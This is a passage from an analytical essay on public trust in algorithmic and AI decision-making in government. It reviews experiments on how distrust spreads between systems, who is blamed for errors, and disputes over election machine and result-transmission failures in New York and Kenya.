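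Longoni and colleagues think people generalize too much, given that government agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own. This is fair if the two systems are unrelated, but if both county offices had licensed the same product, or built their systems on the same general-purpose model, a claimant would have good reason to expect the same faults in both. The experiments gave participants no way to tell whether the systems were related.

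### Two messages that closed the gap

Study 3 varied perceived similarity directly. Some of its 403 participants read that different states use different contractors, and that the resulting algorithms have so little in common that it would be hard to group them together. Participants who read nothing on the subject rated another algorithm's chance of error at 5.28 and another person's at 4.39. Those who read the message gave ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance.

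This is the best evidence for the proposed cause, because the researchers chose at random who read the message. It also counts against the idea that people just expect algorithms to do worse than humans, since the message contained nothing about accuracy. But the message was heavy-handed, and it came from a neutral researcher. The second county's office would be defending itself, and would need to show that its system really is different. Many of its claimants would also have read the newspaper story but not the office's reply.

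The other message that closed the gap was about human oversight. In Study 5, 304 people read about a failure in Michigan and then rated a system that Ohio might use. The average rating was 5.39 when an algorithm made the final decision in both states and 4.60 when a person did. A third group read that Michigan's algorithm had failed but that Ohio's would only make a first calculation before a person decided. Their average was 4.30, statistically indistinguishable from the rating for a person alone.

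In this experiment the human overseer belonged to the second state's system, which had not failed. The result therefore suggests that the neighboring office can reassure its claimants by pointing to a caseworker who makes the final decision. It does not suggest that the first office could have done so if its caseworkers had already approved the 40 wrong refusals. The newspaper would then also be reporting a failure of oversight, and telling claimants at other offices that a person makes the final decision might no longer reassure them.

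The overseer probably also needs to be human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, ran an experiment on who should answer for public-sector AI and who should hold it to account. People considered humans more legitimate than AI systems for holding it to account. An office that uses one AI to check another may catch more errors, but claimants may not find this as reassuring as human oversight.

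### Applying for benefits and trusting the agency

Claimants who distrust an office's AI can choose not to apply. In Studies 6a to 6c, participants rated how likely they were to apply, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). They were less willing to apply for disability benefits if they had read about an algorithm's failure and their own state would also use an algorithm than if they had read about a human failure and their state would use a person (3.15 against 2.63, d = 0.27). The gap was wider for family benefits among parents (3.97 against 2.93, d = 0.55) and for help from a consumer protection agency (4.36 against 3.56, d = 0.52).

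Expected errors explain only part of this reluctance. In each of the three studies, people's ratings of how likely the next system was to err accounted for between a quarter and a third of the gap. The rest may come from a dislike of being judged by an algorithm at all, which people might have expressed without reading about any failure. Survey respondents also lose nothing by saying they would not apply, while someone who needs the money for rent would probably apply anyway.

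Even a small real effect would matter, because people who are put off applying never appear in the office's statistics. The 10,000 claims in the benefits example include the people the AI refused, but not those who read the story and decided not to apply. The office could count and correct its 40 wrong refusals without knowing how many people had been put off.

Longoni and colleagues present Study 8 as a test of trust in government, and it produced the largest effects of all their studies. Its 200 participants read about a failure by an algorithm or a person used by police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that department used an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.02 with the person (d = 1.13).

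The question was about one police department doing one kind of work, so the result is weak evidence about government as a whole. People may have been especially unwilling to let a machine judge whether a child is in danger. As in the other studies, no group rated the department without first reading about a failure. The result still shows that the doubt can spread to an agency that has done nothing wrong, but the effect on a benefits office is likely to be closer in size to those in Studies 6a to 6c.

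Longoni and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only clear-cut errors. In most of the stories, a review or an official reversal had already established that the decisions were wrong. In a contested decision, the losing side may allege an error that the institution denies. It is unclear whether distrust spreads as easily from an alleged error as from a proven one, and this may depend on whom people already believe.

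### Who gets the blame

People who have lost faith in a system may still want someone held accountable for its failures. Critics of government AI have long worried that officials will use it as a scapegoat. Experiments in four countries seem to have produced conflicting results on whether this shifts blame away from officials.

*Signed, Sealed, Counted?* reports American survey experiments on mail-in ballots. An election office compares the signature on each returned envelope with one on file, by eye or with software, and rejects the ballot if the match is too weak. Respondents trusted automated and manual checks about equally. When mistakes occurred, they blamed election officials more than algorithms, although this depended on the type of error and the respondent's party.

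In China, officials seem better able to avoid blame when AI is involved in a decision. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*, described administrative errors to 1,098 citizens. Respondents blamed government authorities less when AI had made or assisted the decision than when humans had made it alone.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held a public organization no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. They held it more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had. This gives an agency that fears blame a reason to buy algorithms instead of developing its own.

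The American and Chinese results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The American ballot experiments compared how much people blamed two parties for the same mistake, while Tao and colleagues' Chinese experiment compared how much people blamed one party for mistakes by different decision-makers. Suppose people rate a benefits office's blame at 8 out of 10 when a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim, but when an AI does so, they rate the office's blame at 6 and the AI's at 4. The office then gets more blame than the AI, as in the American experiments, but less than it gets for a caseworker's error, as in the Chinese one.

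People who put little blame on an algorithm don't necessarily excuse it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that concerns about harm and unfairness increased blame on an AI system's designers and users but had little or no effect on how people judged the system itself. That judgment depended on whether people thought blaming a machine was a suitable response at all. Someone who assigns no blame to the AI may still be furious about the error but see no point in blaming software.

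The Dutch and Chinese results are harder to reconcile, since both teams asked about the public body and varied who had made the decision. The results may differ because the Dutch experiment measured responsibility and the Chinese one measured blame. A person can think that an organization must answer for an error without being very angry about it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* gives this explanation some support. It found that people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and they seem to see less prejudice behind the algorithm's decision. But it also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discriminating through an algorithm. Liability is much closer to responsibility than to outrage, so the choice of word probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

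A set of American experiments gives the most detailed evidence on whether advice from an algorithm shields an official from blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) told 2,765 people about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver who later killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed each of those involved, from 1 to 10.

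A judge who followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation got more blame than a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. A judge who rejected its advice to imprison the driver got about 6% more. Participants did blame the algorithm for bad advice, but did not blame the judge any less. Evidently, a second party can add to the total blame instead of sharing a fixed amount.

The increases were small (d between 0.16 and 0.28) and were not statistically significant in a follow-up with 1,423 people. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or the probation officer also made no detectable difference. It is therefore safer to conclude that the algorithm did not protect the judge than that it made things worse.

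The follow-up offered a possible reason. People who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who thought so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust. Still, it fits an objection claimants could make, that a caseworker who approves whatever the AI proposes is not making the decisions she is paid to make.

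The judge's case conflicts with the Chinese finding that AI assistance reduces blame, even though both studies measured blame on officials. The choice of measure therefore explains only some of the disagreement in this research. The rest could come from the country, the seriousness of the harm (a death, in the judge's case), or whether the story has an identifiable official with a duty to decide. None of these experiments varied all three together. An American or Dutch institution would be unwise to assume that using AI will reduce the blame for a bad decision.

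Tao and colleagues found that respondents assigned more blame when they learned how deserving the victims were. A reporter choosing among many wrongly refused claimants will probably lead with the one readers will pity most.

Coloumbe, in *Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a different question of 8,000 people in Canada. In one part of the experiment, respondents evaluated public services after an error by either AI or public servants. They reacted strongly and negatively when AI made the error. They were indifferent to whether it was a false positive or a false negative, which in a benefits office would mean a wrongful payment or a wrongful refusal. (A claimant who has just received a wrongful refusal is unlikely to share this indifference.)

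The Canadian result does not contradict the Chinese one, because Coloumbe measured opinions of the service rather than blame. People may excuse the officials and still think worse of the office. This could make legitimacy harder to restore. An institution can discipline or replace an official whom people blame and promise that the next one will do better, but a resignation does little to make the next refusal more acceptable if people blame nobody in particular and expect the system to be wrong again.

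### Losing control without an error

AI can also unsettle people's relationship with government when nothing has gone wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analyzed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read three short texts about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described how officials do the work now. Others described AI doing it and stressed the advantages. The rest did the same but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI and lose the human capacity to do the work, that people could not fully contest the AI's decisions, or that nobody could properly see how the AI reached them.

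After each text, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions. Reading about the advantages of AI raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. Participants could evidently expect the government to work better while giving them less say. When the text added any of the risks, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. In the version about dependence, 81.6% of answers were on the "losing control" side of the scale, compared with 45.4% for human officials.

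The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. The AI texts promised improvements, while the human texts described the status quo. A promise to hire more caseworkers might have raised trust just as much. The drop is more informative, because the texts with risks differed from the favorable AI text only in an added paragraph about those risks. But people answered immediately after reading an explicit warning, so the effect could fade.

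A failure could plausibly teach people the same things as the paragraphs Wuttke and colleagues added, though their study did not show anyone a failure. If the claims portal goes down and no one at the office can process a claim by hand, the public learns that the office depends on the portal. If a claimant appeals and gets the same score back, she learns that she cannot contest it. If her caseworker cannot explain the score, she learns that the office doesn't understand its own decisions. The survey's trust questions were about the country's government, not AI or a single agency, so these lessons could damage trust well beyond the office that failed. To establish that they do, an experiment would have to show people an actual breakdown.

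### Personal experience and news

Most people will learn about a failure from the news, while a few will experience it themselves. An experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, summarized in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use of AI* (2026), suggests that the two can have very different effects on opinion. Either an algorithm or a human manager assigned more than 1,500 workers on an online labor platform to paid tasks. Each worker got either the better-paid task that workers tended to want or a worse-paid one. The workers read and sorted expert comments. Some got mostly hopeful comments about AI, some got mostly worried ones, and others got comments about fashion.

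Several days later, the workers answered a seemingly unrelated survey. Having an algorithm as a boss had made them less satisfied and worse at the task, but it had not changed their views on whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing or welfare, even when the algorithm had given them the worse job. Reading comments about AI did change their views. Hopeful comments raised support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction by 12 percentage points, and worried comments lowered it by 8. Initial skeptics also became more favorable after reading about the benefits. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

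The workers who got the worse job had received an unwelcome decision, but nobody had shown them that it was a mistake, so they are closer to the 1,960 claimants whom the benefits office correctly refused than to the 40 it wrongly refused. Margalit and Raviv also measured support for AI in government rather than expectations about a particular system, so their result doesn't contradict algorithmic transference. It may also help explain why a published story can do so much more damage than the failure it describes. Before the story ran, the 40 claimants had no particular reason to connect their refusals with the government's use of AI elsewhere. The newspaper made that connection for them and for thousands of readers who had never applied for benefits.

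Because information moved opinion in both directions, an institution may win back some support by explaining what its AI does well. But the hopeful comments in the experiment came from outside experts, and the workers had not read about a scandal just beforehand. Claimants who hear the same arguments from the office that refused them have much more reason to be suspicious.

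## How a technical fault becomes a claim that the decision was unfair

Readers can think worse of the benefits office's AI after the newspaper story without accusing anyone of cheating. To make that accusation, they need a reason why somebody would have wanted the error. Such a reason is easier to find in an election than in a benefits office, because the sides in an election want opposite results.

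The accusation tends to develop in steps. A machine fails, and someone records it, perhaps a voter who films a screen or a poll worker who reports a dead scanner. People on the side that lost, or expects to lose, then suggest who stood to gain. Much then depends on whether the institution can show that nobody used the fault to change the result. In Kenya in 2017, the Supreme Court annulled a presidential election after the electoral commission failed to give full access to its servers.

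A refused claimant could similarly argue that the office was short of money and tuned its AI to refuse borderline claims. All 40 errors in the newspaper story did save the office money, but the reporter had looked only at refusal letters. If the office could show that its AI also approved many people who did not qualify, the claimant's argument would look much weaker.

### How much suspicion a fault justifies

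Some suspicion after a fault is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible fault has a 60% chance of occurring if the vote is rigged and a 30% chance if it is honest. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the fault doubles the odds of rigging. A voter who began at 5% suspicion moves to about 10% (odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19), and a voter who began at 40% moves to about 57% (odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 3). Both have reasoned correctly from the same fault, but only the second now thinks rigging is more likely than not.

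Officials then count the paper ballots by hand, and the totals match. Suppose a match has a 95% chance if the vote was honest and a 5% chance if somebody rigged it. A match is then 19 times as likely under an honest vote, so it divides the odds of rigging by 19. The second voter's estimate of the chance of rigging drops to about 7%, well below what it was before anything went wrong.

A matching hand count reassures her only if she believes that a rigged election would have produced a mismatch. If she thinks that whoever rigged the machines also controls the hand count, she expects a match either way and learns nothing from it. If she is unsure who controls the count, the match is still weak evidence that the election was fair. The table shows these cases, again with illustrative numbers.

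| Suspicion of rigging | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 5% | 40% |
| After the fault | 10% | 57% |
| After a matching hand count that riggers could not control | Under 1% | 7% |
| After a matching hand count that riggers had an even chance of controlling | 5% | 41% |
| After a matching hand count that riggers certainly controlled | 10% | 57% |

If there is an even chance that the riggers control the hand count, the match only cancels the effect of the fault. A second hand count by the same people would add little, because it would match for the same reason as the first. It would help more to have different people count or watch.

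The doubling also assumes that the voter was following one particular place and learned that its machines had failed. But Nissenbaum (2026) points out in *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* that voting machines malfunction somewhere in every election. Suppose ten counties each have the chances of a fault given above, independently of one another. At least one fault is then 97% likely in an honest election and almost certain in a rigged one. Hearing only that some county had trouble should move the second voter from 40% to about 41%. Someone who sees a video of the broken machine but nothing about the places where voting went smoothly can easily give it far more weight than that.

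### The scanners in New York's 17th district

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, scanners across Westchester County, just north of New York City, failed to accept paper ballots. The fault was in ordinary software, not AI. Part of the county lies in New York's 17th congressional district, where Republican Mike Lawler was defending his seat against Democrat Cait Conley in one of the country's most closely watched races.

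Early explanations involved the ballots, whose barcode had a problem, according to O'Bier (2026) in *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*. Yi and Campbell (2026) report in *Voting machine snafu may delay results in NY House race* that by the evening the New York State Board of Elections had given a more specific cause. The scanners needed a programming update to read the ballots, and machines in only one municipality had received it. That fits the report by Katz (2026), in *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’*, that scanners failed in all but one of the county's municipalities.

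The two explanations may describe the same fault, because a scanner without the update might not recognize the barcode. Still, a suspicious voter could take the change of explanation as a sign that officials were hiding something. *Jenkins plans to move ahead with panel reviewing what happened* (Katz, 2026) reported that the county executive, Ken Jenkins, promised a thorough review and said a week later that he would go ahead with a bipartisan panel. The county was still preparing the review at the end of November, so the state board's explanation was the best available but did not come from a full investigation.

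*Ballot machine glitch hits New York county in tight House race* (Okogba, 2026) reports that before the election was decided, supporters of President Trump with large online followings, including the activists Laura Loomer and Scott Pressler, claimed without evidence that Democrats were trying to "steal" it. Equipment problems in Florida prompted similar claims the same day, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

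In New York, the suggested motive did not fit the geography well. Conley was hoping for a strong turnout in northern Westchester, while Lawler's political base was in neighboring Rockland County. If broken scanners had driven voters away, they would probably have hurt Conley, the Democrat.

A more plausible accusation was that somebody could add, remove or alter ballots before they were scanned. Poll workers put completed ballots into emergency bags, which the state board said were secure and under the control of both parties, following a long-established procedure. The county board said that poll workers turned no voters away.

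Joint control is useful because a voter who distrusts one party may still trust the other. Suppose the second voter in the worked example knows that staff from her own party are guarding and counting the ballots, so she puts the chance that riggers control the count at one in ten. A matching hand count would then lower her suspicion from 57% to about 16%, compared with 41% if she put that chance at one in two. But Westchester put the emergency ballots through scanners, so a voter who suspected the software would have wanted a separate check of the scanner results against the paper ballots.

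The two parties also sought a joint court order setting out how to count the ballots. If both campaigns agree to a method before they know whom it favors, the loser will find it harder to attack later. Even so, Lawler said that afternoon that "we need to have an answer tonight", while Conley stressed counting every vote. The state board said it would not sacrifice accuracy for speed.

Lawler then conceded before the count was finished. Scalia's *Mike Lawler concedes race to Cait Conley in NY-17* (2026) reported the concession at 11:03 that night. Lawler told supporters that once Westchester had counted its votes, "it's gonna be pretty clear that we will be short", according to Raw Story's *'We will be short': Mike Lawler concedes* (2026), which credits the quotation to Spectrum News.

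News 12's *Westchester County scans 79,447 emergency ballots as counting continues* (2026) reports that staff from both parties scanned 15,467 emergency ballots on the Wednesday and 63,980 on the Thursday. These preliminary figures cover the whole county, not just its part of the 17th district. The county announced on 10 November that it had scanned all the emergency ballots, according to News 12's *Board of Elections* (2026). Conley won the seat, and the county's results were official by the end of the month, according to News 12's *Democrats sweep Westchester County legislature after election results certified* (2026).

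Lawler had the most to gain from the fault, and his campaign could have taken it to court. His concession probably did much to keep it from becoming a serious dispute over the seat. It is harder to tell how much the emergency procedure helped, because Lawler expected to lose even after the remaining ballots were counted and so had little reason to fight over them. A candidate leading by 300 votes with those bags still unopened would have had a much stronger reason to question them.

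Some local candidates were closer to that position. Five days after the election, new totals had narrowed several county races, according to News 12's *Updated vote counts narrow several Westchester races as ballot counting continues* (2026). Totals often move as officials count more ballots, but a candidate whose lead is shrinking can say the ballots arrived late because of the fault.

An earlier breakdown in New York shows another way to respond when people suggest that a fault was deliberate. In 2022, ballots from seven towns in Washington County would not go through the machines, possibly because the printer had not cut them quite square. Poll workers put them in an emergency box for a hand count. "It has nothing to do with fraud," the county's Republican elections commissioner, Tom Rogers, told WRVO (2022). Republican voters had more reason to believe him than to believe a Democrat,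 since he would have had good cause to complain if he thought the other party was cheating.

### Touchscreens and Democratic suspicions

Two weeks before the Westchester breakdown, most of the complaints had come from Democrats. *Why reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (Swenson and Goldin, 2026) describes early voters in Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas who tapped one candidate's name and saw another light up. The voters could generally correct the choice and cast the ballot they intended, sometimes with help from a poll worker. Some still concluded that somebody had set up the machines to help Republicans.

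The best-known complaint came from Stella Parton, sister of the singer Dolly Parton. She reported that a machine in Nashville had got her choice wrong three times, and wrote, "Don't let them rig this election." Nissenbaum reports that Tennessee officials concluded she had most likely kept touching the wrong part of the screen, and found no evidence of deliberate vote switching.

Officials may be unable to say more than "most likely" about such a complaint. In Westchester they could produce the paper ballots that the scanners had rejected, but the Nashville dispute was about where a finger had landed, and the voter had no better proof than the officials did. She can confirm that her vote is right on the final ballot, but she still won't know why the screen was wrong the first time.

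Touchscreen errors are also misleading because of who reports them. In a two-candidate race, a voter whose tap registers wrongly always sees her choice move to the opponent. Suppose a badly adjusted screen misreads the taps of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans. If Democrats are more worried about rigging that year and only they post videos, every video will show a vote moving to the Republican, even though the errors affected both parties equally.

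This may help explain why supporters of either party make the accusation so readily. Voters of both parties have made similar complaints over the years, and Nissenbaum lists episodes in Mississippi in 2019 and in Georgia and Illinois in 2024. In 2026, Trump supporters accused Democrats over scanners in Westchester County, which leans Democratic, and Democratic voters suspected touchscreens in five states that Trump won in 2024. People seem to be most suspicious of machines in places where the other party is strong, but a handful of news reports can't establish that or show that the parties make such claims equally often. Many of the touchscreen complaints came from people describing their own vote, while the best-known claims about Westchester came from national political figures online.

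### Separating the fault from the loss

People lose or gain confidence in elections even when they haven't heard of any fault. In the Pew surveys described earlier, 21% of Trump voters thought officials had run the election well after his defeat in 2020, and 93% thought so after his victory in 2024. In the States United panel, Democrats' confidence rose by 17 points across the 2026 midterms, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose by five points.

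Swenson and Goldin cite an AP-NORC poll showing that many Democrats went into those midterms having lost trust in election results over the previous four years, and that many saw interference by the president as a major concern. Democrats' confidence evidently recovered once their party had done well, despite the touchscreen complaints.

The election result is also evidence about rigging, so partisanship need not explain all of this. Suppose the second voter, who starts with 40% suspicion, is a Republican who fears that Democrats are rigging the vote. Suppose also, again only for illustration, that Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if they rig it and a 50% chance if they don't. A Democratic victory should then raise her suspicion to about 52%, even without a fault. If she also sees a fault that doubles the odds of rigging, her suspicion reaches 68%. A pollster who interviewed her before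 and after would record a rise of 28 points and might blame the scanners for all of it, although the result alone would have raised her suspicion by 12 points.

The same reasoning should make winners less suspicious. A Democrat who thought there was a 40% chance that Republicans were rigging the vote, and who gives them the same chances of success, should lower that figure to about 21% when the Democrats win. Careful reasoning would therefore produce some of the gap between winners and losers. But it cannot easily account for a swing as large as the one among Trump's voters, many of whom had also spent weeks in 2020 hearing him say that the election was stolen.

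To isolate the effect of a fault, researchers would have to measure losing voters' confidence before and after the election, and compare the change in places where machines failed with the change in similar places where they worked. If confidence fell by 15 points in the first group and 10 in the second, the fault would account for about five points. National surveys are badly suited to this. Westchester has about a million of the country's 340 million residents, so a sample the size of the States United panel would include about four of them on average. The rise in distrust that the panel recorded among Republicans is therefore much better evidence about the midterm result than about the scanners.

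### An experiment in which everybody lost

An experiment, unlike an election survey, can hold the result constant. Fulay and colleagues tested whether seeing more of the people behind a decision would help those on the losing side accept it. They asked 181 online workers in the United States to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. However participants voted, the final screen told them that the decision had gone the other way.

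The researchers gave about half the participants a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views before they voted. Separately, they showed about half the participants a chart after they voted. The chart used an AI's predictions to place other people along a line from opposition to support, and participants could click on a person to read about that person's experiences and hear recordings from the interview.

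Among people who had not been interviewed, seeing the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, rose by only 0.34, and that result was less certain (p = 0.06). The chart did not measurably change support for the policies, so it seems to have made people more accepting of a loss without persuading them that the other side was right.

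The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust in the outcome. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. That estimate is imprecise because each of the four groups had between 42 and 48 people. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants may have felt more invested and so reacted worse when the decision went against them. If so, an institution that invites long personal testimony and then rules against the people who gave it could lose some of the goodwill it hoped to gain.

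Some participants suspected foul play even though they had seen no malfunction. In follow-up interviews, one who had not seen the chart called the system a "black box" and said it was "rigged". Another, who had seen the chart, wondered whether the vote percentages were real, but stopped doubting them after hearing their own recording, which convinced them that the profiles belonged to real participants.

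The participant's first suspicion was right. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had decided the outcome in advance and selected profiles whose average support matched it. Participants who favored the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly favored it. The chart would have looked equally convincing whether the result was real or invented, so in the terms of the worked example it should not have changed anyone's odds, yet it raised trust. A matching hand count can justify greater trust because a rigged vote would probably have failed it, but this chart increased the descriptive legitimacy of decisions that had no normative claim to acceptance.

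The experiment had other limits. The simulated decisions had no real consequences for participants, and the researchers could not tell which parts of the chart had made the difference. Every participant received a losing decision, so the researchers could not compare losers with winners. They also did not show anyone a system fault, so the experiment does not establish whether such a chart would calm people who have just watched a scanner reject their ballots.

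## Elections in which the transmission of results failed

When the scanners failed in Westchester County, nobody knew the totals until staff had scanned the emergency ballots. In Kenya, Nigeria and Honduras, the difficulty comes after the count. Officials count paper ballots by hand at each polling station, in front of party representatives, and then have to get tens of thousands of totals to the capital. Losing candidates in all three countries have disputed presidential elections in which the transmission went wrong. The transmission systems were ordinary software, not AI.

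### From polling station to national tally

The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017) describes how Kenya's system for transmitting results was supposed to work in that year's presidential election. After the count, the presiding officer at each of 40,883 polling stations would write the totals on a paper form, Form 34A. The officer would then type the same totals into an electronic kit, photograph the form, and send the figures and the photograph to the constituency and national centers at the same time. The paper form would go to the constituency center, where another official would add up all the Forms 34A on a Form 34B. In Nairobi, the chairperson of the electoral commission would add up the Forms 34B and declare the winner.

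The electronic copy protects a count by recording it early. Suppose a polling station counts 300 votes for one candidate and 200 for another, and a photograph of the form reaches the capital within minutes. Anyone who later changes the form to 400 and 100 has to explain why it differs from the photograph. If the photograph is never transmitted, officials in the capital may first see the figures two days later, when everyone knows how many votes the trailing candidate still needs. People who were not at the count then can't tell from the form whether it was altered.

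A breakdown in transmission can discredit votes that officials counted correctly, because a voter can watch the count at her own polling station but not at the other 40,882. The order in which results arrive can also mislead voters. Polling stations without mobile coverage are mostly rural and tend to report last, so if rural voters prefer one candidate, the lead can shrink or change hands late in the count without any cheating.

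### Kenya in 2013: the technology failed and the result stood

Kenya adopted electronic transmission of election results because people had stopped believing its paper tallies. More than 1,000 people died in violence after the disputed 2007 presidential election. An official inquiry, the Kriegler Commission, found the tallying and announcement of results so confused that many Kenyans lost whatever confidence they had in them. It recommended a secure system for sending each polling station's results directly to the national center.

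Kenya first used an electronic system to transmit results in a general election in March 2013. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Odinga & 5 others v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2013), the commission declared that Uhuru Kenyatta had won 50.07% of the vote and Raila Odinga 43.31%. A Kenyan candidate needs more than half the votes to avoid a second round, and Kenyatta passed that threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes out of more than 12 million.

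Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis report in *Digital Dilemmas* that electronic kits for identifying voters failed at some point in more than half of polling stations. The first results to reach the capital included an implausibly large number of rejected ballots. The commission then announced that its system had multiplied the number by eight, but nobody has ever explained how. Soon afterwards, results almost stopped arriving because a server could not handle the volume of data.

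The fault with the rejected ballots was especially damaging because it bore on whether there would be a second round. Kenyatta's lawyer told the court that the count of rejected ballots on the electronic display had reached 300,000. He argued that including them in the total could lower a candidate's share from 53% to 49%. Voters who watched the count rise and then collapse saw an unexplained error move the result across the 50% threshold.

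The commission fell back on paper forms to declare the result. Odinga and others petitioned the Supreme Court, which ordered a check of the forms, accepted that the manual process had worked, and upheld the result. *Verdict on Kenya's presidential election petition* (The East African, 2013) criticized the judges for dealing with the failed technology in just seven paragraphs.

Odinga's side alleged that someone had deliberately caused the breakdown to make rigging easier, but it struggled to produce evidence. Cheeseman and colleagues argue that it had relied on the technology to police the commission and had no party agent in more than 10% of polling stations. The ruling settled who would be president but did not restore the confidence of opposition supporters or of many neutral commentators.

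### Kenya in 2017: missing forms and closed servers

Kenya's parliament responded to the 2013 breakdown by making electronic transmission of presidential results a legal duty. The amended Elections Act required the electoral commission to send the results electronically, on the prescribed forms, from each polling station to the constituency and national tallying centers, then verify them and publish the forms online.

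Less than a week before the election of 8 August 2017, Chris Msando, the commission's acting head of information technology, was murdered. But voting day went much better than in 2013. Domestic observers found the new kits at 97% of polling stations and working at 92% of those. Results appeared on a website that anyone could search by polling station. On 11 August the chairperson declared that Kenyatta had beaten Odinga by 8,203,290 votes to 6,762,224, or 54.27% to 44.74%.

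The figures on the website had arrived faster than the forms meant to support them. When the chairperson declared the result, the commission had not received results from 11,883 polling stations, as it publicly admitted. Three days after the declaration, it told Odinga's side that it could not yet supply all the Forms 34A. The next day, it admitted that it lacked authentic forms from 5,015 polling stations, which it said represented up to 3.5 million votes.

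Kenyatta led by 1.44 million votes. The figure of 3.5 million votes was probably an upper limit, because 5,015 polling stations of average size would have produced about 1.9 million. Creating Kenyatta's whole lead at those stations would have required moving about 720,000 votes from Odinga to him, or nearly two in every five cast there. Fraud on that scale seems unlikely, but the commission did not have the forms that could have ruled it out.

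The commission's main excuse was that some 11,000 polling stations had no 3G or 4G coverage, which it had announced only two days before the vote. The judges did not accept that this was a failure of technology. They reasoned that the commission should have known where the network was weak, and that officials could have traveled to a place with a signal in a few hours at most. The affected areas included counties with fairly good roads.

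The commission also argued that the figures on its website had no legal status and were mere "statistics". Kenyatta's lawyer compared electronic transmission to a matatu, a Kenyan minibus, and said that only the passengers mattered. The comparison misses the purpose of sending results early. If results are missing for two days, people will reasonably want to know what happened to them in that time.

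Odinga's side claimed that hackers had entered the system and changed the results, and on 28 August the court ordered the commission to give both sides read-only access to the records on its servers. The commission withheld details of its internal firewalls, saying this would make the system vulnerable. It supplied a hard disk of previously downloaded logs instead of live access to the login records, and refused to say where the logs came from. It granted partial live access late on 29 August, but nobody could view the logs. Two independent computing experts appointed by the court reported that the commission was clearly reluctant to comply.

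The judges treated the refusal as evidence against the commission. They said it left them no choice but to accept the petitioners' claim that either outsiders had got into the system and interfered with the data, officials had interfered with it themselves, or the commission had bungled transmission and could not verify the results. The court did not find that anyone had hacked the election. It also found no proof of criminal intent by any official and no misconduct by Kenyatta.

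A commission's refusal to grant access can justify a large increase in suspicion. Suppose a commission with something to hide would refuse four times in five, and an honest but defensive one would refuse one time in five. A refusal then multiplies the odds of rigging by four. The voter in the earlier example, who put the probability of rigging at 57% after a visible fault, would now put it at 84%, a larger increase than the fault itself caused.

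### Process against numbers

On 1 September 2017 the court annulled the election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. Mutuma (2021), in *Kenya’s annulled presidential election*, calls the decision the first of its kind and says it drew applause abroad and a more mixed reaction at home.

The commission's lawyers argued that flaws in transmission could not void an election with such a large margin. The judges replied that elections "are not only about numbers" and compared them to a school mathematics problem, in which pupils have to show their working as well as the answer. If the commission could not show how 40,883 counts became one total, the large margin proved little, because it came from the same unverified process.

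The petitioners' legal argument depended on the word "or" in section 83 of the Elections Act. The majority read the section to mean that a petitioner could succeed by proving either that an election had violated the principles in the constitution and electoral law or that irregularities had affected the result. One of those principles was that the system must be verifiable. The petitioners therefore did not have to show that Odinga had won, or how many votes were wrong.

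The majority added that not every irregularity voids an election, since hardly any election would then survive. But the problems here went beyond late transmission. Of the 291 Forms 34B that court staff examined, 56 had no watermark and five lacked the returning officer's signature, although a commission director had sworn that all the forms carried security features. The commission produced only a certified copy of Form 34C, the document on which it had declared the result. It also did not satisfactorily explain why some 460,000 more people appeared to have voted for president than for governor on the same day.

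Ndungu (2017), dissenting in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, held that none of the problems was deliberate or in bad faith, that they lay outside the voters' control, and that they should not override the voters' choice. Voters whose polling stations had counted their ballots correctly lost their votes because of what officials did afterwards.

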